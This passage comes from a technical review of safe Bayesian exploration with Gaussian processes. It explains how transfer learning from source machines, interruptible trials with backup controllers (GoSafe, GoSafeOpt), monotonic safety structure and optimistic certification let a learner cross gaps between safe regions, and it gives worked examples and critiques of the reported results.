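Here q_s and r are independent Gaussian processes with kernels k_s and k_r, so the covariance between the target's value at x and the source's value at x′ is k_s(x, x′). This covariance still decreases with distance, but the source data can lie on both sides of the gap. The target's value at an input far from every target trial can therefore be strongly correlated with a nearby source measurement. The posterior formulas stay the same, except that the data now include both source and target readings.

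Suppose the source data are so dense and accurate that q_s is known. Then only r is uncertain, and the local-exploration theorem applies to r instead of q. Far from all target trials, r has a mean of zero and its prior standard deviation s_r, so the learner certifies x if

q_s(x) − β^{1/2} s_r ≥ T.

With T = 0, a multiplier of 2 and s_r = 0.2, the source must have a value of at least 0.4 at x.

The weak point is s_r, which the learner estimates from target trials that at first all come from the near side of the gap. Suppose the two machines differ by about 0.1 there, so the fitted s_r is 0.1. If the source has a value of 0.5 across the gap, the lower bound for the target is 0.3, and the learner certifies the input. But the new machine might have a worn bearing that matters only at high speeds and lowers q by 0.6 across the gap. The true value would then be −0.1, and the learner could not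 have detected the problem from trials on the near side.

Li and colleagues also test a more flexible model, the *linear model of coregionalisation*, which learns how strongly the two functions are correlated. In a simple version, both functions have prior variance 1 and a correlation of ρ at the same input. If the source has a known value v at x and there are no target trials nearby, the target has a mean of ρv and a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). For T = 0 and a positive v, the learner certifies x if

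ρ ≥ β^{1/2} / √(v² + β).

With a multiplier of 2, the correlation must be at least 0.97 for v = 0.5, 0.89 for v = 1, and 0.71 for v = 2. This condition and these numbers are not in the paper. With a moderately similar source, the learner can therefore reach only inputs where the source was very safe.

For their toy function, Li and colleagues use the source q_s(x) = sin(10x³ − 5x − 10) + sin(x²) − 1/2. With data from this source, the two-task model certifies inputs in the right-hand region, which the single-task model couldn't reach. But copying the source's safe region would be dangerous, because at x = 0.75 the source's value is 0.14 while the target's is −0.21.

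The extra data also slow the calculations, because the matrix to invert has a row for every source and target reading. Li and colleagues fit q_s to the source data once and reuse that part of the calculation in every round. In their largest test, this reduced the time for the final model fit from 503 seconds to 18.5. The coregionalisation model took 4,358 seconds, and a model without source data took 10.5.

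### Six tests of transfer

Li and colleagues compared three transfer methods with two baselines on six data sets, always with a multiplier of 2. One baseline was ordinary safe active learning, which used only target data. The other was a meta-learning method, which set the Gaussian process's parameters from the source data and then kept them fixed.

| Data set | Systems | Inputs | Source readings | Seed trials | New trials |
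| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GP1D | Pairs of random functions | 1 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| GP2D | Pairs of random functions | 2 | 250 | 20 | 100 |
| Branin | Variants of a standard test function | 2 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Hartmann3 | Variants of a standard test function | 3 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| PEngine | One engine under two sets of conditions | 2 | 500 | 20 | 100 |
| GEngine | Two related engines | 13 | 500 | 20 | 200 |

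The table gives the average number of separate safe regions that each method entered on GP1D, GP2D and Branin. A region counted as entered if at least one trial fell inside it.

| Method | GP1D | GP2D | Branin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference model, source fitted first | 1.79 | 2.77 | 2 |
| Difference model, fitted jointly | 1.78 | 3.00 | 2 |
| Coregionalisation model | 1.78 | 2.68 | 2 |
| Meta-learning | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1 |
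| Single-task | 1 | 1.29 | 1 |

On these three data sets, the transfer methods also correctly certified much more of the safe area than the baselines did, and they certified few unsafe inputs. Their predictions were more accurate too, but this comparison favours them because the test points came from the whole safe area, including regions that the baselines never entered.

Transfer doesn't always get the learner across the gap. Every GP1D target had at least two safe regions, so an average of 1.79 regions reached means that at least a fifth of the runs never left the first one.

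The single-task average of 1.29 on GP2D shows that a learner without source data sometimes crosses a gap. Li and colleagues nevertheless write that the baselines cannot jump to disconnected regions. Their theorem allows a learner to cross gaps of ordinary size, and the random functions produced many scattered regions, some of them small. The way they counted regions may also explain part of the average. They divided the area into grid cells and joined only cells that shared a side, so two safe areas that touched at a corner counted as separate. Some crossings may also have gone through unsafe inputs, since about 4% of the single-task trials on GP2D were unsafe.

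On Hartmann3 and PEngine, the single-task method eventually covered the whole safe area, so transfer only reduced the number of trials needed. Li and colleagues suspect that these targets have no clearly separated regions. On GEngine, the two difference models covered the safe area with far fewer trials than the baselines. The coregionalisation model at first classified too many unsafe inputs as safe, and improved only when they refitted it after 100 trials. They couldn't count regions on these three data sets because of noise or too many dimensions, so all the direct evidence that transfer crosses gaps comes from synthetic functions.

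Their choice of functions also favoured transfer. They kept a test case only if the target had at least two separate safe regions and every one overlapped a safe area of the source. For at least two regions, the overlap had to cover more than 5% of the whole space. This excluded targets with a safe region that the source data would have missed, so the region counts measure how far transfer reaches when the source is informative. The filter still allowed regions that were safe in the source but unsafe in the target, so the tests could reveal misleading certificates.

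The GP1D, GP2D and PEngine datasets also matched the method's assumptions unusually well. Li and colleagues drew the synthetic GP1D and GP2D functions from a two-task Gaussian process with Matérn-5/2 kernels, which their models also use. The PEngine responses came from a two-task Gaussian process fitted to the engine measurements, which is also the kind of system the method assumes.

The next table gives the percentage of trials that were unsafe. On PEngine, there were none.

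| Method | GP1D | GP2D | Branin | Hartmann3 | GEngine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference model, source fitted first | 1.4 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Difference model, fitted jointly | 2.1 | 4.8 | 0.04 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Coregionalisation model | 1.6 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 9.0 |
| Meta-learning | 2.5 | 9.5 | 0 | 16.0 | 23.5 |
| Single-task | 0.5 | 4.2 | 0 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

Li and colleagues are too generous in concluding from these figures that all the methods are safe. The multiplier is meant to limit the risk of each trial to about 2.3%, but every method exceeded that on GP2D and Hartmann3, so the fitted models were overconfident. Transfer was about as safe as the single-task method on those two sets, but less safe on GP1D and GEngine. Source data can also do harm. The meta-learning method had the highest rate of unsafe trials on four of the five sets and still rarely found a second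 region.

More source data helped on the Branin test function up to about 100 readings. In a separate Branin test with 20 or 30 readings per source, three sources worked much better than one, and a fourth added little.

None of the tests used an unrelated source. Li and colleagues expect that, with such a source, a model able to ignore it would perform like the single-task method, and any other model might fit poorly. The difference model can't ignore the source, because it always adds q_s to its prediction. If the source is irrelevant, r has to cancel q_s, which the learner can discover only where it has target trials.

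The source data must also cover the far side of the gap. A simulation can provide that data safely, but an earlier machine can provide it only if someone has already run trials there.

### Trials that the learner can interrupt

For a static safety function, choosing an unsafe input means running an unsafe trial. But a robot's trial takes time, and the robot may be in no danger for the first second under a bad controller. If a computer monitors the robot and switches to a trusted controller soon enough, the robot can try a setting that nobody has certified as safe.

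*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) extends SafeOpt using this idea. Each input pairs a controller setting with a starting state. The safety value of a pair is the smallest safety margin during the run, with T = 0. The algorithm has three stages.

1. Run SafeOpt over the controller settings, always from the normal starting state.
2. Vary the starting state as well, to learn which settings keep the robot safe from which states. These settings become the backups.
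3. Try an uncertified setting from a state that has a backup. If the robot reaches the edge of the set of states with known backups, switch to a backup. If the run finishes without a switch, add the new setting to the safe set and return to stage 1.

An uninterrupted run gives the learner a new seed, which may lie in a different safe region, and SafeOpt can expand from there. An interrupted run shows only that the setting led to states where the learner had no backup, so the setting may still be safe. The algorithm keeps a list of these settings and may try them again once it has backups for more states.

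GoSafe can therefore jump across a gap between settings, but not between states. The robot has to stay in states with a known backup, and the learner expands that set of states in small safe steps. The learner can discover a distant setting if a run with that setting passes only through such states, like the trip around the boulder in the earlier rover example.

Baumann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every run satisfies the constraints at all times. They also prove that the learner finds the best safe setting to within ε, provided that a run with that setting never touches the edge of the largest set of states for which the learner can safely acquire backups. If the best controller briefly swings the robot through unfamiliar states, the learner will keep interrupting it. The proofs assume valid Lipschitz constants, a valid norm bound, a safe seed, and continuous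 monitoring of the state.

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor balances a pole by rotating the arm that carries it. The learner tuned two gains, each between 0 and 1, using a kernel with a lengthscale of 0.01. It ran 20 trials in stage 1 and 100 in stage 2. In stage 3 it had to interrupt most trials, but it eventually found a second safe region, where the best controller was slightly better than any in the first. The pole did not fall in any run.

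These results show that the method can work on real hardware, but the learner needed more than 100 extra trials for a small improvement. The runs also used a fixed β of 3, not the much more cautious value in the theorem.

### Collecting backups without extra trials

GoSafe's second stage becomes impractical when the state has more than about three dimensions. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) avoids that stage by collecting backups during ordinary safe runs. If a controller takes the robot safely through a series of states, it is a valid backup from each of them, because what happens next depends only on the current state and the controller. A single run can therefore supply hundreds of backups.

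To decide when to switch, GoSafeOpt uses a Lipschitz ball around each stored state. Let m be a lower confidence bound on the smallest safety margin in the stored run. Let L be the most that this margin can change per unit of distance between starting states, and Δ the farthest the robot can move between two measurements. The new controller may continue as long as some stored state, at a distance d from the robot, satisfies

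m ≥ L · (d + Δ).

With m = 0.5, L = 2 and Δ = 0.05, the robot must stay within 0.20 of the stored state. If the computer measures half as often and Δ doubles, this distance falls to 0.15.

The Δ in the condition makes sure that the switch comes in time:

1. Suppose the robot passes a check at a distance d from a stored state.
2. By the next measurement it has moved at most Δ, so it is at most d + Δ from that state.
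3. If the computer now starts the stored controller, the margin is at most L · (d + Δ) smaller than in the original run. The condition guarantees that this doesn't make it negative.

The bound also covers every state between the two measurements. The argument holds only if safety depends on the worst moment of a run, such as the closest approach to a wall. It would fail for a limit on total energy, because two parts of a run can each stay below the limit but together exceed it.

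Sukhija and colleagues prove that every run is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Their guarantee of finding the best setting applies only if, at some point, the learner's safe set includes settings from which ordinary safe expansion can reach the best one. If the best setting is across a gap, some interruptible trial must first succeed on the far side. The theorem doesn't establish when this will happen, though the paper gives further conditions under which it does.

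In one test of GoSafeOpt, a simulated robot arm with seven joints had to reach a target, and the learner tuned two controller parameters. A grid search had found two separate safe regions. Over 20 runs of 200 trials each, SafeOpt stayed in the region where it started and barely improved on its initial controller, which was already almost the best there. GoSafeOpt found the second region, and its best controller came within 0.007 of the optimum from the grid search.

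On average, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, and about four of the 4,000 were unsafe. The failures happened during ordinary certified exploration, not during the interruptible trials. Sukhija and colleagues expect that SafeOpt would have had similar failures if it had started in the other region.

In the second task, the arm had to follow a path, and the learner tuned four parameters. GoSafeOpt again did considerably better than a version of SafeOpt designed for more parameters, and neither had an unsafe trial. Sukhija and colleagues report that GoSafeOpt also outperformed SafeOpt on a path-following task with a real arm.

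A backup is useful only if someone can still act on it. In *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Losalka and Scarlett (2022) point out that it may be impossible to change a drug dose once a patient has taken it. The values of L and Δ are also hard to establish. Sukhija and colleagues suggest estimating Δ from controlled runs with the initial safe controller, but a new controller could move the robot faster than it moved in any of those runs.

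### Safety functions with a known shape

If q has a simple global form, trials on one side of a gap can determine its values on the other. A straight line is the simplest case:

- Exact trials at x = 0 and x = 1 return 1 and 0.8.
- If q is a straight line, q(x) = 1 − 0.2x, so with T = 0 every input from 0 to 5 is safe.

At x = 3, the line's value is 0.4. From the same two trials, a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel, lengthscale 1 and prior variance 1 gives a lower bound of −1.92 there, taken two standard deviations below the mean. Noise has little effect on the line's safe range. If each reading could be off by 0.01, the line would still be certain to be safe up to x = 4.59.

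The safe region of a linear safety function has no gaps, because it lies entirely on one side of a single boundary. For there to be a gap to cross, the function must be nonlinear. For example, if inputs are safe when q(x) ≥ 0, then q(x) = x² − 4x + 3 is safe up to x = 1 and again from x = 3. A learner that knows q is quadratic can work out that q(4) = 3 from exact measurements at 0, 0.5 and 1. The prediction is 21 times the first measurement, minus 48 times the second, plus 28 times the third. Errors of up to 0.01 in each measurement can therefore shift the prediction by as much as 0.97, which still leaves the learner able to certify that x = 4 is safe. Errors of up to 0.05 could shift it by 4.85, which is too much for the learner to certify x = 4.

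Losalka and Scarlett describe an approach that samples only the seed until those readings alone expand the safe set, possibly far enough to include the best safe input. They consider it most suitable for linear or polynomial kernels, under which a few coefficients determine the whole function. This is dangerous because the function may have that form only locally. For example, a spring's force is almost exactly proportional to its extension until the metal starts to yield, and even careful measurements of small extensions won't show where that happens.

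### When less is always safer

A much weaker assumption also helps. Losalka and Scarlett assume that the learner controls one variable, here called u, that only ever makes the system less safe as it increases. In a drug trial, u could be the dose, and in robotics it could be the speed of a movement. The other inputs x can affect safety in any smooth way. They also assume that u = 0 is safe for every x. (In their paper, safe means *below* a threshold, which is converted here.)

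These assumptions connect the whole safe region. To get from one safe input to another, the learner can lower u to zero, change x while u stays at zero, and then raise u to the desired level. Every input on this route is safe, because lowering u never reduces safety. In effect, the seed extends across all values of x.

One of their test functions illustrates this. With T = 0, it corresponds to

q(u, x) = 2 − (1 + u)(1 + cos 10x),

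for u from 0 to 1 and x from 0 to 2. At u = 1 there are three separate safe stretches, from 0.16 to 0.47, 0.79 to 1.10 and 1.41 to 1.73. A learner that kept u at 1 would face two gaps, but at u = 0 every x is safe. The gaps exist only because u is fixed.

For each x, the M-SafeUCB algorithm finds the highest u at which the lower confidence bound on q still reaches the threshold, or uses u = 0 if there is none. It then tries the most uncertain of these (x, u) pairs. It doesn't need to know a Lipschitz constant or work out which trials could enlarge the safe set.

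Losalka and Scarlett prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and the final set contains only safe inputs. The final set also includes every safe input whose margin is greater than ε, where ε shrinks roughly like γ_N/√N after N trials. Unlike SafeOpt's time limit, this bound doesn't grow with the number of candidate inputs, so it also works for continuous domains. The result assumes a valid norm bound B.

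In a simulated drug trial, toxicity rose with both the dose and the patient's age, each on an artificial scale. A patient of age 1 could tolerate a dose of up to 0.44, and one of age 2 only 0.22. M-SafeUCB located this boundary almost exactly without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt and a method that always tried the most uncertain safe input were also safe and identified the safe region about equally well. M-SafeUCB's main practical advantages were that it ran more trials near the safety limit and needed much less computation than SafeOpt. The problem's structure is what makes every safe input reachable, and other algorithms can use that structure too.

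Lower settings are safer in some systems but not in all. An aircraft that flies too slowly can stall, and a patient who receives too little insulin can be in as much danger as one who receives too much. In such systems, trying the lowest setting first could be unsafe, and a learner that marks every setting below a safe one as safe would be wrong.

### Seeds in several regions

A person who knows a safe input on the far side of a gap can give it to the learner. SafeOpt's theory allows the seed to have several separate parts, and the learner then expands from each.

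In the earlier example with straight line segments, the safe regions run from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 12. If a learner starts at x = 3, the highest value it can find is 1. If an expert adds x = 7, where q = 0.5, the learner can also explore the second region and find the maximum of 1.5 at x = 9, with no other change to the algorithm.

Li and colleagues consider the need for such seeds a practical obstacle, because experts must supply safe data from every region. The expert has to know that the region exists and identify a safe point in it. The learner uses seeds without checking them, so if the expert is wrong, the mistake won't show up before the trial. Evidence from another machine is also less reliable for a seed than it may seem, because a seed copied from an old machine includes no margin for the difference between machines. A two-task model at least subtracts such a margin.

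### Accepting some unsafe trials

If occasional failures are tolerable, the learner can cross gaps without further knowledge. Li and colleagues mention that lowering the threshold T can be enough for small gaps, where q falls only briefly and slightly below T. For example, if q never falls below −0.03 in the gap and the system can tolerate −0.05, setting T to −0.05 removes the gap. The engineer must be sure that the lower limit is harmless.

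A bolder option is *optimistic certification*, which accepts an input if it could plausibly be safe. Instead of the lower confidence bound, the upper one has to reach the threshold:

μ(x) + β^{1/2} σ(x) ≥ T.

With a multiplier of 2, this rule accepts any input with at least a 2.3% chance of safety, instead of the usual 97.7%. If T = 0 and the prior variance is 1, an input far from all data has an upper bound of 2, so the learner may go there at once, with a 50% chance of an unsafe trial. If T = 1, the learner may still go there, with an 84% chance of an unsafe trial.

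This can be attractive in high dimensions, where cautious steps cover very little of the space. In ten dimensions, a ball of radius 0.3 has about six millionths of the volume of a ball of radius 1.

The rule can't prevent violations, but it does limit how large they are in total. If the confidence intervals are valid, q(x) is at least μ(x) − β^{1/2}σ(x). Since the upper bound reaches T, q can fall short of T by at most 2β^{1/2}σ(x). A large violation is therefore possible only where the model is very uncertain, and the trial then reduces that uncertainty. For prior variance 1, the standard link between variance and information gain limits the total shortfall over N trials to

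2β^{1/2} √(2Nγ_N / ln(1 + σₙ⁻²)).

The average shortfall per trial goes to zero if βγ_N grows more slowly than N, but the bound on it can shrink slowly. With a multiplier of 2, a noise variance of 0.01 and an information gain of 10, the bound is 0.83 over 100 trials. Even if the information gain stayed at 10, reducing the bound to 0.083 would take 10,000 trials. The bound also doesn't rule out a disastrous first trial.

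Baumann et al. and Sukhija et al. counted how often a constrained optimiser with no certified set violated its constraints. In two runs on the Furuta pendulum, it found a controller about as good as GoSafe's after 28 and 18 trials. It was much faster than GoSafe, partly because Baumann et al. gave it a lengthscale ten times as long. But it caused 10 failures in the first run and 7 in the second, while GoSafe caused none. On the simulated path-following task, it performed as well as GoSafeOpt but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials per run, while GoSafeOpt had none.

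Baumann and colleagues also mention a compromise in which the user sets a maximum number of failures beforehand. That makes sense if each failure has a known, limited cost, such as a replacement propeller, but not if the first failure could destroy the machine or injure someone.
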